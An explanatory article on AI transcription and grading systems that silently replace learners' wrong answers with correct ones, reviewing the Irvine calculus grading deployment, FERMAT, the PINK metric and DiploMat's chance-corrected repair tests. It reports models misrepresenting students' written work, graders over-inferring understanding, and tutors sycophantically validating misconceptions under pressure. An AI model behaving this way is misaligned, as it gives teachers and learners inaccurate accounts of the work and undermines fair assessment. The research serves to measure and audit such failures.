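# Silent correction of learners' errors by AI tutors and grading assistants

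## What silent correction is and where it enters

Silent correction occurs when an AI system replaces a learner's work with the expected answer without reporting the change. It can happen when software turns a photographed worksheet into text, when software marks that text, or when an AI tutor discusses it with the learner. Some researchers call it over-correction or autocorrection. It usually leads to a false acceptance, in which the system marks a wrong answer as right.

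A calculus quiz at the University of California, Irvine, asked for the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above. One student factored the numerator, cancelled the common factor to get x + 2, and then wrote 3 + 2 = 6. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, ran the same transcription prompt on this page three times. The first two runs kept the student's 6, but the third returned 3 + 2 = 5 without marking the change. A grader working from the third transcription would see no arithmetic error to deduct for, so the student's mark could depend on which run the grader received.

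### From the page to the score

Yu and colleagues used their grading system during three terms of 2025, on 20 quizzes in a two-course calculus sequence with more than 1,000 students. Their quantitative results come from the spring term and cover nearly 800 of those students. The quizzes made up about 10% of the course grade, and the teaching assistants' scores remained the official ones; the AI scores were for reference only. The system works like this:

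1. Students write on a standard answer sheet that has one box for the solution and another for the final answer. Software cuts the scanned page into these boxes and processes each one separately.
2. A model transcribes each box into LaTeX, a typed notation for mathematics. For this the Irvine group settled on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and put the text of the problem into its prompt.
3. A model compares the transcription with a reference solution (the model answer that a grader receives for comparison) and with a rubric that lists what earns points. This was mostly GPT-4.1-mini again, with o3-mini, an OpenAI model for multi-step reasoning, on a small set of algebra-heavy questions.
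4. The student gets an email with a score and written feedback for each question.

In step 3 the grading model sees only the text, not the page, so it cannot recover anything that changed in step 2. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain as widely used and studies it on 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from a university circuit analysis course.

The model in step 2 is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The older technology is optical character recognition (OCR), software that matches marks on a page to characters, though many papers now use "OCR" for both. A VLM generates its transcription piece by piece, and the ink, the neighbouring lines, the problem statement and patterns learned in training can all influence each piece. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) gives the example of the typo "prbolem",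 which a VLM may return as "problem", while a traditional system outputs the letters in the image.

That contrast slightly overstates how faithful the traditional systems are. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, found that some VLMs corrected spelling unpredictably, fixing one error and leaving another. DocTR, the conventional recogniser in the comparison, did not appear to correct spelling, but it altered the text by misreading letters.

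A VLM also has an advantage, because it can use context to make sense of messy handwriting. On 171 difficult solutions, Yu and colleagues rated 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcriptions as acceptable, against 55% for Mathpix, a commercial tool that aims at literal transcription. They counted any transcription good enough to grade from as acceptable, so the 84% does not measure how often the model reported exactly what the student wrote.

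### Where the learner's work can change

Silent correction is best documented in transcription. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) call a reading faithful when it reports the written symbols, and they call a transcription a repair when it turns a false equation into the true one. In their example, a student writes 37 × 9 = 533 and the VLM transcribes it as 37 × 9 = 333, the correct product. When they ask the same model to read only the first digit of the student's answer, it correctly reads a 5. So a repair can happen even when the model can read the handwriting.

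The altered symbol can also be in the middle of the working. In another Irvine solution, a student summing a series with terms 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ wrote 3⁴⁻¹ in the denominator of the second term. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed this as 3⁴⁺³, which is correct for the series.

Even when the transcription is faithful, the grader can silently correct an answer while interpreting it. The University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025) describes a science question about heat and the motion of particles. A student mentions a rise in temperature, and the grading model credits the student with understanding that the particles move faster. A human teacher could not infer that from the answer. Zhai, one of the researchers, calls this "over-inferring". It is hard to tell from outside whether the model in some sense supplies the missing reasoning or just responds to a keyword, and the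 score is the same in both cases.

In mathematics, a grader may silently correct a student's method by assuming that a correct final answer came from correct reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the problem contains negatives. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule fails for (−5) − (−8). A grader that accepts the answer as proof of the reasoning has in effect replaced the student's unsound method with a sound one. The human reviewers at Irvine found a similar problem. Besides transcription failures, they found that the AI was too lenient towards explanations that followed the familiar steps of the rubric but contained incorrect reasoning.

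The evidence here is weaker than for transcription. Anyone can compare an altered transcription with the original page and find the digit that changed. A grader's misinterpretation leaves only a score and perhaps a comment, and an auditor has to infer the misinterpretation from those.

A tutor can also correct an error silently in its own reply. Suppose a learner types that 3 + 2 = 6 and the tutor answers that yes, the limit is 5, and moves on to the next problem. The learner's error is still in the conversation, but the tutor has replied as if the learner had written 5. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, has a coding rule that covers this. Annotators mark a mistake as not recognised if the tutor ignores it, accepts it or builds further reasoning on it. The tutor can get credit without stating the error if it asks a guiding question aimed at it. A general request to go through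 the steps again does not count, since it could just as well follow a correct answer.

The coding rule is broader than silent correction. A tutor that agrees that 3 + 2 is 6 has also failed to recognise the mistake, but it hasn't replaced the mistake with a correct answer. When a learner sends a photograph instead of typing, an error can disappear while the tutor is reading the image, before they discuss it.

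### Two causes

Nobody pressured the model to change the 6 into a 5. The prompt contained the problem and a request for a transcription, and the student was not present. This kind of silent correction is assumption-driven, meaning that in such a context the model assigns the correct symbol a higher probability than the evidence on the page warrants.

The other cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or please the user. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition comes from Sharma and colleagues, who call a model sycophantic when it favours responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test that requires three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or an appeal to authority. The model's response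 must shift towards that cue. The shift must also compromise what they call epistemic integrity, which includes grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises and appropriate correction. The test comes from a position paper with a 48-item annotation pilot and is not a settled standard, but it is precise enough to apply.

This definition clearly excludes the Irvine page. Even if the student's written claim that 3 + 2 = 6 counts as a cue, the second condition fails because the transcription moved away from that claim. A model that was agreeing with the student would have kept the 6. The looser definition from Sharma and colleagues excludes the case for the same reason.

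With tutors the two causes are easier to confuse. Li and colleagues count it as a shift towards the user when a model omits a correction or proceeds as if a false premise were true, but a tutor that passes over an error because it expected correct work looks the same. The difference is whether the behaviour depends on pressure from the learner. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "pedagogical sycophancy", as distinct from ordinary factual error, for a tutor validating a misconception after the learner has pushed for agreement, for example with "my notes say I'm right" or "please don't tell me I'm wrong". Their test dialogues hold the misconception fixed and vary only the kind of pressure and the learner's confidence. If an error goes uncorrected even when the learner states it neutrally and asks for nothing, sycophancy is a poor explanation.

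Sycophancy can also lead to silent correction. In one form of pressure that Kasneci and Kasneci study, the student defends a beginner's mistake with advanced jargon, for example by bringing relativity into an introductory mechanics problem. A tutor that gives in may then justify the claim by reasoning in the advanced setting. If it credits the learner with a defensible statement that the learner never made, the pressure has led it to replace the learner's work.

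### Errors that look similar

Ordinary misreading also changes the work, but with no bias towards the right answer. The Irvine transcription with the altered exponent contained both kinds of error, since the model also dropped part of a nested fraction, apparently because of the nesting. A single changed digit can be hard to classify, because a model that often mistakes one digit for another will sometimes produce the correct one by chance. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore compare the number of repairs they observe with the number expected from the model's own digit confusions.

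Inventing a solution is a separate fault from silent correction. When an answer box was blank or nearly so, GPT-4.1-mini sometimes generated a full solution to the problem, even when explicitly told to transcribe. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes, so that none was empty, and by prompting the model to identify any text in the image and convert it into LaTeX. An invented solution can earn undeserved credit, as a silently corrected one can, but there was no work for it to replace. An auditor would use blank sheets to check for invented solutions and planted errors to check for silent correction. Planted errors are known mistakes put into test material so that the auditor can count how many disappear.

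Leniency is a deliberate decision that someone can defend. Under the Irvine rubrics, the grader was not to deduct for a small discrepancy in the final answer if it probably came from transcription and the solution steps clearly supported the correct value. This published rule is sensible, but it combines badly with silent correction. If the student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6 copies the 6 into the final-answer box, but the transcription of the working changes it to 5, the steps now support 5. The 6 in the box then looks like a transcription slip, which the grader should forgive under the rule.

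Correction can also be open, as when the user asks for it. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025) introduced FERMAT, a benchmark of handwritten solutions with deliberate errors. One of its tasks is to correct the error, so a model that writes the right value has done what the user asked. *When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (2026) asked 15 VLMs to transcribe the same material and counted the same right value as a failure, because it hides the mistake the assessment is meant to detect.

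Silent correction is hardest to distinguish from good reading. In one Irvine solution, a student left out the parentheses in (2/3)ⁿ and drew a minus sign so faint that 1 − 2/3 could pass for the mixed number 1⅔. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the parentheses and read the minus sign. Mathpix transcribed the work more literally and made several errors, and the student lost a point in the grading that followed. Yu and colleagues approve of GPT-4.1-mini's reading and call it "correct intent recovery".

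That seems right for the minus sign, since a faint mark has to be interpreted somehow. The parentheses are different because the student did not write them. Whether adding them is harmless depends on the construct, the knowledge or skill the quiz is meant to measure. It is probably harmless in a quiz on infinite series, but in a quiz on algebraic notation it would damage validity, the degree to which evidence supports how a score is interpreted and used.

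### Why it is hard to notice

Most transcription errors are noticeable even without the original page, as when Mathpix turned one student's "divergent" into "dougunt". A transcription that repairs the learner's own error gives no visible sign of the change, because the result is a well-formed, true statement. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama conclude that no consistency check can detect such a repair, nor can any grader that relies on the transcription. They work with single equations. In a longer solution, the learner's wrong value may reappear in a later line and reveal the change, unless the error was in the last line.

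The usual safeguards tend to miss silent repairs. Among the few cases that the Irvine system flagged for human review were correct final answers that had received less than full credit, but a repaired answer tends to get full credit. The system also flagged large variation between repeated runs of the grading model. Those runs all used the same transcribed text, so a repair made during transcription would be the same in every run. Average scores don't help much either. The AI scores at Irvine averaged 0.40 points below those of the teaching assistants, and an average that low can still include a few marks that are too high.

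Learners are unlikely to report a silent correction. Handwriting recognition was among the most frequent complaints in the Irvine survey, which 301 students answered, but students have little reason to complain about a misreading unless it loses them a point. They may not even be able to see one that earns them a point, since the example message that Yu and colleagues reproduce contains the score, the feedback and a warning about occasional mistakes, but not the text that the grader worked from.

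A correct grade doesn't prove that the model read the learner's work correctly. Sun and colleagues show a solution whose circuit diagram the model misread in places the rubric didn't cover, so the grade was correct and didn't reveal the errors. Finding such errors requires comparing the model's transcription with the original page.

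## Testing whether handwriting is transcribed as written

To compare transcriptions with pages in bulk, an auditor needs pages whose exact content they already know. The test then goes like this:

1. Obtain handwritten work together with an exact record of the symbols on each page.
2. Plant errors in the work, and note for each one the wrong symbol and the correct symbol.
3. Transcribe the pages with the model, prompt and settings that the real system will use. Do this several times per page, since the Irvine repair appeared in only one run out of three.
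4. Count how many of the planted errors the model repaired.
5. Compare the count with the number of repairs that unbiased misreading would produce by chance.

FERMAT supplies material for the first two steps, a scoring method called PINK deals with the fourth, and DiploMat adds the fifth.

### Pages with known content

Real student work is the obvious material for this test, but to count corrections in it, someone must first find every mistake and work out what the correct version would have been. For *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) collected more than 6,000 mathematics answer sheets from students and cut them into images, which a team of over 50 annotators spent two months labelling. The labels keep what the student wrote, including misspellings and miscopied numbers, and leave out anything the student crossed out. Guo and colleagues ran 13 systems on these images and on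 other handwriting, and saw models correct writers' mistakes and insert plausible steps that nobody had written. They did not count the corrections separately from other transcription errors.

The labels may also contain errors. A model drafted them, and human experts corrected the drafts in two rounds. If a draft had corrected a student's error, the experts had to notice that a sensible line differed from the page by one digit. They presumably caught most of these changes, but any they missed would count against a model that transcribed the page faithfully.

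Planting the errors avoids both problems. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* took this approach for its benchmark, FERMAT, starting with about 850 solved problems from textbooks for grades 7 to 12 and from competitive exams. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to convert the problems into LaTeX, checked the output by hand and kept 609. They then gave GPT-4o each correct solution, along with instructions for a particular kind of mistake and three examples, and had it rewrite the solution with that mistake. GPT-4o sometimes planted a different error or changed nothing, so the researchers checked every altered solution. Finally, 43 people copied the altered solutions by hand, using different kinds of paper and ink, and photographed them with their phones. The researchers checked that each photograph showed the intended error.

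This produced 2,244 handwritten solutions. Of these, 611 contain computational errors, such as copying 45 from the question as 54, and 609 contain conceptual errors, such as (a + b)² = a² + b². Another 255 have errors of notation, such as a swapped operator, and 429 have errors of presentation, such as a length in kilograms. The remaining 340 have only harmless changes, such as a renamed variable, and test whether a grader reports errors where there are none.

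Some of these are more useful than others for counting repairs. When a solution has one wrong number, it is easy to check whether the transcription corrects it. But on 101 pages the planted error is that the steps are in the wrong order, so there is no single symbol for a model to correct.

FERMAT's main weakness for this purpose is that GPT-4o invented the mistakes and people copied out the finished text, so nobody made the mistakes while solving a problem. The pages vary in handwriting and lighting as real homework does, but they probably show fewer signs of hesitation or second thoughts. The problems also come from widely used textbooks, so a model may have seen some of the correct solutions in training, which could make it more likely to repair errors than on a new quiz.

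FERMAT tested whether nine VLMs could detect, locate and correct the errors. It was not designed to measure faithful transcription, but in one version of the detection task the model first transcribed the page and then looked for errors in its own transcription. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on pages with and without real errors) of 0.64 this way and 0.65 when it worked directly from the image. An auditor can't tell from such a score why a model missed an error. The model may have repaired the error while transcribing, or transcribed it faithfully and then failed to recognise it.

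### Why text-overlap scores miss repairs

Researchers usually score a transcription by how much it overlaps with the reference text. BLEU, a common measure from machine translation, calculates the proportion of one-, two-, three- and four-token runs in the output that also occur in the reference, where tokens are words or symbols, and combines the four proportions into one score.

Suppose a student's solution has 200 tokens, and the model transcribes it perfectly except that it corrects one wrong digit. The change breaks the match for one of the 200 single tokens, two of the 199 pairs, three of the 198 triples and four of the 197 runs of four. The BLEU score is still about 98.7 out of 100, although the transcription has removed the error that a grader needed to see. Dropping a harmless bracket would lower the score by the same amount.

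Measures based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, have the same problem. The hardest multi-line solutions that Guo and colleagues collected from students average 489 characters, so correcting one digit changes about 0.2% of the text. The best of the 13 systems reached a similarity of only 56% on the benchmark's hard set, and a few corrections more or less wouldn't be noticeable in that score.

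A faithful transcription can also get a low overlap score. The same formula can be written in several ways in LaTeX, for example x^2 and x^{2}, and a model loses points if it chooses a different one from the reference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Image Over Text*, criticise both BLEU and edit distance for this reason, and propose comparing the characters in the rendered images of the two formulas instead. That should remove the penalty for harmless differences in notation, but a repair would still count as only one wrong character among many.

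PINK, short for "Penalized INK-based score", explicitly penalizes over-correction. Jin Seong and colleagues presented it at the EMNLP conference in 2026, in *When VLMs 'Fix' Students*. A language model grades each transcription against a rubric, so that meaning counts rather than the exact string of symbols. On FERMAT pages, PINK ranked the 15 VLMs in a substantially different order from BLEU. GPT-4o was penalized heavily because it corrected aggressively, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked as the most faithful transcriber. Both models are now old, but the difference matters when choosing a newer one, because a ranking by BLEU can favour a model that rewrites students' work.

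Human experts preferred PINK's evaluation in 55.0% of cases and that of BLEU, a cruder measure, in 39.5%, which is a real but modest advantage. PINK also depends on the model that does the grading. If that model tends to treat work as correct, it might miss some of the changes it is supposed to penalise, so an auditor who uses PINK should check a sample of its penalties by hand.

A model can also correct an error by chance when it misreads the handwriting. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama object that a count of corrected errors therefore mixes how often a model misreads with what its misreadings produce.

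### How DiploMat estimates chance

DiploMat, which appeared in November 2026, uses recorded pen strokes from CROHME, a series of competitions in recognising handwritten mathematics. The CROHME data identify which strokes belong to each symbol, so Kawakatsu and Ishiyama could arrange one writer's digits and signs into an equation with a single addition, subtraction or multiplication. Because they assembled the images themselves, they know what each one contains without having to label it.

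Each false equation has a true partner that differs from it in one digit, either in the result or in one of the numbers being combined. The two digits differ by 1, 2 or 3, and the handwriting of every other symbol is identical in both images. In a third version of each equation, a handwritten triangle replaces the operator, so the digits look the same but can no longer be inferred from the arithmetic.

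The triangle version shows how often a model confuses one digit with another when it has no reason to expect a particular answer. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama record these confusions in a table C, where C[5,3] is the probability that the model reads a written 5 as a 3, and C[5,5] is the probability that it reads the 5 correctly. They add a small constant to each count so that no probability is zero.

They then look at the model's misreadings of the false equations. They use only those that keep the operator and the number of digits in each number, since a repair always does. For each of these misreadings they calculate q, the probability that random digit errors would have produced exactly the true equation:

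q = ∏ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − ∏ C[wᵢ, wᵢ])

Here wᵢ is the written digit at position i, tᵢ is the digit of the true equation at the same position, and ∏ is the product over all positions. The numerator is the probability of reading every digit as it appears in the true equation. The denominator is the probability of misreading at least one digit, and we divide by it because the calculation covers only cases in which the model has made a mistake.

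The student wrote 533, where 333 is correct. With illustrative rates of C[5,3] = 0.02, C[5,5] = 0.95 and C[3,3] = 0.98, the probability that the model misreads the 5 as a 3 and reads both 3s correctly, giving 333, is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0192. The probability that it misreads at least one digit is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0876. So q ≈ 0.0192 / 0.0876 ≈ 0.22, which means about 22% of the model's misreadings of 533 should be 333 by chance alone.

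That covers only the three digits of the result, but the formula includes every digit in the equation. If the model also reads each digit of 37 and 9 correctly with a probability of 0.98, q falls to about 0.13, because the model can now misread the equation in more ways that don't produce the true one.

The sum of q over all these misreadings is E, the number of repairs expected from ordinary confusion. O is the number that actually occur. If O/E is close to 1, the repairs are probably just misreadings. If it is 10, the model writes the correct equation ten times as often as its own confusions would produce it.

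The calculation assumes that errors at different positions are independent and that a digit's neighbours don't affect how often the model misreads it. If these assumptions make E too small, O/E will be too large. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore passed a model only if the lower bound of its 95% interval for O/E, calculated from 10,000 random resamplings of the writers, was above 2. Even if the true E were twice their estimate, that error alone could not make a model pass. They also required a significant result after correcting for the number of models tested.

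Kawakatsu and Ishiyama chose the confusion-based method after an earlier test failed, which affects how much weight each result can bear. The earlier test compared how often models repaired false equations with how often they misread true equations as false, and required at least four of five models to show more repairs. They concluded that this comparison ignored how often each model misreads digits. They disclose this history and treat only one later test as fully confirmatory. For that test, they fixed the criterion and required at least 8 of 10 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) to meet it, then generated 300 new pairs of equations from 105 writers.

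### What the held-out test found

Nine of the ten open models met the criterion. Each model read every image three times, for a total of 900 readings of false equations per model. Repairs made up 0.9 to 8.0% of these readings. The ten models made 431 repairs in total, compared with about 42 expected from their confusions.

| Model | Meets criterion | O/E | 95% interval of O/E | Repairs (O) | Expected (E) | Share of readings |
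|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 19.5 | 9.1 to 32.6 | 72 | 3.7 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | yes | 18.4 | 6.8 to 57.3 | 62 | 3.4 | 6.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | yes | 15.2 | 6.8 to 28.9 | 61 | 4.0 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | 7.3 | 4.0 to 11.4 | 58 | 8.0 | 6.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | yes | 9.1 | 4.7 to 23.0 | 49 | 5.4 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 6.6 | 3.6 to 12.3 | 41 | 6.2 | 4.6% |
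| Gemma-4-31B | yes | 12.7 | 4.6 to 38.3 | 30 | 2.4 | 3.3% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | yes | 11.1 | 5.3 to 23.9 | 26 | 2.3 | 2.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | yes | 7.9 | 3.8 to 20.9 | 24 | 3.0 | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | no | 2.1 | 0.3 to 9.3 | 8 | 3.8 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | yes | 7.7 | 3.7 to 15.3 | 31 | 4.0 | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 6.8 | 2.1 to 28.1 | 11 | 1.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | 3.5 | 0.8 to 7.5 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.1% |

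The last three rows are commercial models. GPT-6 Luna clearly met the criterion, but it read erratically in general. Only a third of its transcriptions of true equations had the form of an equation with one operation. GPT-6.1 Sol did not meet the criterion, but this isn't evidence that Sol never repairs. It misread so rarely that the interval is wide, from 0.8 to 7.5, and is compatible with either no bias or a strong one.

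Claude Opus 5.5 made almost as many repairs as Sol, but its confusions predicted fewer repairs, so it passed with a lower bound of 2.1. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama decided to test it only after seeing the results for the other two models. The "yes" for Opus and the "no" for Sol are therefore a poor reason to prefer either model. Both transcribed about 94% of the true equations exactly, but Sol transcribed only 86% of the false ones correctly and Opus 83%. Repairs account for only about one percentage point of the drop, so false equations seem to cause other misreadings too.

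The share of readings is the more practical number for someone who runs a grading system. If a fifth of the answers in a batch are wrong, the rates for the open models imply 2 to 16 false acceptances per 1,000 answers. These are few compared with all the other errors a grader can make, but each one favours a learner who made a mistake.

Models can rank very differently on the two figures. In an earlier DiploMat test with 400 other pairs, GLM-4.6V-Flash repaired only 1.8% of its readings of false equations, but that was 31 times the rate expected from its confusions. Qwen3.5-9B repaired 10.4%, with an O/E of 12. The share of readings repaired determines how many marks will be wrong, while O/E shows whether misreadings tend towards the correct answer. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama recommend reporting both alongside ordinary accuracy, but warn against ranking models by O/E because its intervals are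 so wide.

Such a test is cheap to run. For each commercial model, the 3,600 readings, including the true equations and the triangle versions, cost about 1,260 to 2,030 yen.

The wording of the request also matters. A grading system may ask for the student's answer instead of a transcription, and an auditor who tests only the transcription prompt would miss corrections made in response to that request. On the same 300 pairs, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked the models which number the student had written after the equals sign. When Gemma-4-12B misreported this number but gave the right number of digits, its answer was the correct result of the calculation in 36 of 49 cases. For InternVL3.5-38B, this happened in 33 of 51 cases.

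### Could misreading explain the repairs?

The argument depends mostly on the estimate of E, so that estimate needs checking. As one check, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama counted how often models wrote placebo digits, which were neither the written digit nor the correct one. If the method tended to exaggerate, there should be an excess here too, but there was none, with O/E between 0.00 and 0.65. When they allowed only placebo digits within three steps of the written one, as the correct digit always is, O/E was at most 1.17.

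They also estimated the confusions from images that show only the digits, with no operator or equals sign. With this estimate, nine of the ten open models again had a lower bound above 2 on the held-out pairs. Seven still did when E was doubled, and five when it was tripled. So for most of the models, though not all, an error in E would have to be quite large to account for the result.

Another possible explanation is that the handwriting was hard to read. If a digit could be a 3 or a 5, a person or a model might reasonably use the arithmetic to decide. To test this, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama kept only the equations in which the model had read every digit correctly in all three readings without the arithmetic. Nine of the ten models still met the criterion on these equations. Of the 431 held-out repairs, 218 changed a digit that the same model had read as written in all three of its digits-only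 readings.

In one check on legibility, the two authors transcribed 60 of the false equations without knowing which were false. One read 53 as written and the other read 57, and none of their mistakes produced the true equation. In another check, four specialised recognisers, trained on handwritten mathematics but not on large amounts of general text, made only 3 repairs in 1,600 readings of false equations, compared with the 1.5 predicted from their confusions. This test might have missed a real effect, since it had only a 55 to 92% chance of detecting even a tenfold excess of repairs.

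Kawakatsu and Ishiyama chose all these controls after seeing the main results, so they are weaker evidence than the held-out test. But the controls agree with each other and with separate experiments in which the models reported the written digit when asked for it alone but changed it when transcribing the whole equation. Illegible handwriting may well explain some repairs, but it does not seem to explain most of the excess.

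### From clean equations to real scripts

The DiploMat images are much cleaner than a scanned quiz. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama degraded the held-out images to resemble scans, only seven of the ten models met the criterion. They had required eight, so this test failed. Nine models met the criterion when the images were blurred, and eight did when the images had added noise and compression.

The ten models made fewer repairs on the scan-like images, 235 instead of 431, which is the opposite of what would happen if bad scans made them rely more on the arithmetic. The expected number fell proportionally less, from 42 to 31, but repairs were still about 7.6 times as frequent as expected overall. The models also produced fewer misreadings that kept the form of the equation, and only such misreadings can be repairs. A model may have to recognise an equation before it can repair it. The counts can't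 show whether a particular model has stopped repairing or now makes too few repairs to detect.

The type of mathematics matters too. Seven of the ten models met the criterion on sums and products written in columns. On inequalities made false by changing one digit, there was no clear excess, with O/E between 0.57 and 1.62. This is probably because many different digits can make an inequality true, so no single digit stands out as the expected answer.

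DiploMat's closest test to a student's script uses the photographed pages from FERMAT. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama selected 232 solutions in which the planted error is one wrong whole number directly after an equals sign. Each of the ten open models transcribed every solution three times. The models replaced the wrong number with the correct one in 7 to 32% of the transcriptions, far more often than on the clean equations.

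Kawakatsu and Ishiyama could not calculate a proper O/E here, because they had no readings of the same handwriting in correct equations from which to estimate each model's confusions. They had planned to assume that a misread number is equally likely to be any number at the same distance from the written one. That assumption was badly wrong, since other numbers at the same distance appeared only 0.04 times as often as expected, and they therefore treat the planned result as uninterpretable. The only remaining result is from a simple comparison they made afterwards, in which the correct number appeared in 1,040 readings across all ten models and a placebo number at the same distance appeared in 3.

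Random misreading is unlikely to have produced a difference of that size. It is less clear why the rate is so much higher than on clean equations. A FERMAT page includes the question and the rest of the solution, so the correct number may be easy to work out or even appear on another line. The tasks and images also differ. The 7 to 32% should not be read as a rate for homework in general, because of how the errors got onto the page.

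Tests on clean synthetic equations cannot show what happens in a real grading system. A typical DiploMat error is a random change to one digit, whereas students' errors often come from applying a wrong rule consistently, as when someone expands (a + b)² as a² + b² and then calculates correctly from there. The later lines then support the wrong value, which might keep the model from correcting it, or the model might recognise a familiar exercise and restore the standard solution. DiploMat's prompt also omits the text of the problem, which the Irvine prompt included. Including it gives the model more information about what the answer should be, and DiploMat cannot show how much this raises the rate of correction.

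The 3 + 2 = 6 page from Yu and colleagues shows that a model can also correct a real student's mistake. But one page and three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Kawakatsu and Ishiyama list student work as untested.

An auditor who has real scripts can still use the placebo comparison, which needs no table of confusions. For every wrong number a student wrote, the auditor notes the correct number and picks another wrong number that differs from the written one by the same amount. If a student wrote 533 and the answer is 333, the placebo could be 733. If the model's transcriptions contain the correct numbers far more often than the placebo numbers, the transcription errors are biased towards the right answer. The auditor needs a person to read the original pages first, without seeing the model's transcription.

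## Why models write the expected answer

A model that transcribes 37 × 9 = 533 as 37 × 9 = 333 could do so for several reasons. The 5 may be hard to read, and the model falls back on the arithmetic. The model may tend to fix false equations, whether typed or handwritten. It may not register the 5, or it may register the 5 and then override it while writing out the equation. Which remedies are worth trying depends on the cause, since better scans should help when the 5 is hard to read but won't stop the model from overriding a digit it has registered.

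Illegible digits seem to account for few of the repairs in DiploMat. Most models repaired equations far more often than chance even when they could read the digits with the arithmetic removed. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also measured how often each model misread the altered digits as the correct ones when the image had no operator or equals sign. Those rates predict only 14 of the 431 repairs in the held-out test.

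### The same digit in two equations

To test the other explanations, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama took 300 handwritten digits from 101 writers and used each one as the last digit of two equations. A handwritten 4, for example, could end 11 + 3 = 14, which is true, and 11 + 8 = 14, where the answer should be 19. The pixels of the 4 are identical in both images, so if a model writes 9 more often in the second equation, the handwriting can't be the reason.

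All ten open models wrote the other digit more often when it fit the arithmetic, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points. The four specialised recognisers showed almost no difference. The other digit was always one that models often confuse with the written one, which makes the effect easier to detect. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama repeated the test with randomly chosen digits, the effect was about two-thirds as large and stayed above zero in nine models.

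When the models were asked for only the digit in that position, the effect shrank to between 0 and 4.4 points and was clearly above zero in only four models. So the models mostly read the digit as written when reporting it alone, and changed it more often when transcribing the whole equation.

The difference in format between a single digit and a line of LaTeX might have affected the result, so Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked for both in one reply, first the digit and then the equation. For the false equations, up to 13.7% of a model's replies gave the written digit and then an equation containing the correct digit. The opposite mismatch occurred in at most 1.4%. The first mismatch is the most direct evidence of an override, because the model has already reported the written digit when it writes a different one.

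The order of the two requests matters. When the equation came first, the digit that the models reported afterwards tended to agree with it, even when they had repaired the equation. A system that asks a model to confirm a digit it has just transcribed may therefore only get the same repair again. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama chose these one-reply experiments after seeing other results, but they fixed the criterion for the main same-digit test in advance.

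### Is it a habit of fixing false equations?

The ten models rarely corrected false arithmetic when copying typed text, so their corrections elsewhere can't be explained simply by a general tendency to fix it. In another post hoc test, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the models the held-out equations as typed LaTeX and told them to copy each one exactly. No model wrote the true equation for more than 0.7% of the false ones, and five models never did.

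The comparison with handwriting isn't quite even, because the standard image prompt asks for a transcription without insisting on an exact copy. But the difference remained when the image prompt included a sentence forbidding corrections. Six of the ten models still met the criterion for making repairs more often than chance, and one of them repaired 6.2% of its readings.

The repairs also depend on the particular calculation. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested false equations with a wrong digit in the result. In readings that kept the numbers on the left-hand side, the models wrote the true result 543 times, compared with the 27 predicted from their ordinary confusions. They never wrote the result of a different operation on the same numbers, such as the sum instead of the product, although chance predicted two or three cases. So the models aren't just favouring familiar-looking numbers.

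A model may also misunderstand the request. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked which number the student had written, some models may have taken this to mean the number the student should have written. With the result erased from the image, one model still reported a number in 71% of its answers. Gemma-4-12B and InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 2% and 8% of theirs, but their corrections also became rare when the question asked for an exact copy. Of their wrong transcriptions with the right number of digits, only 2 of 17 and 2 of 22 then matched the correct result, a much smaller share than for the original question.

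Misunderstanding could therefore explain some of the corrections models make when answering questions. It is a weaker explanation for transcription, where the prompt asks for the expression in the image and most models kept correcting errors even when told not to.

### Does the model register the written digit?

A model's final text doesn't show what information it extracted from the image. Researchers can investigate this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained probes to identify the written digit from the activations for the part of the image that contains it.

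On the false equations, the probes identified the digit in more than 99% of the images for both Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models wrote that digit in only 80% and 57% of their transcriptions. Some of the other transcriptions contain different misreadings or output that the scoring program could not interpret, so not all of them are repairs. But the models had clearly registered the digit. A probe can't show whether a model uses the information that the probe finds.

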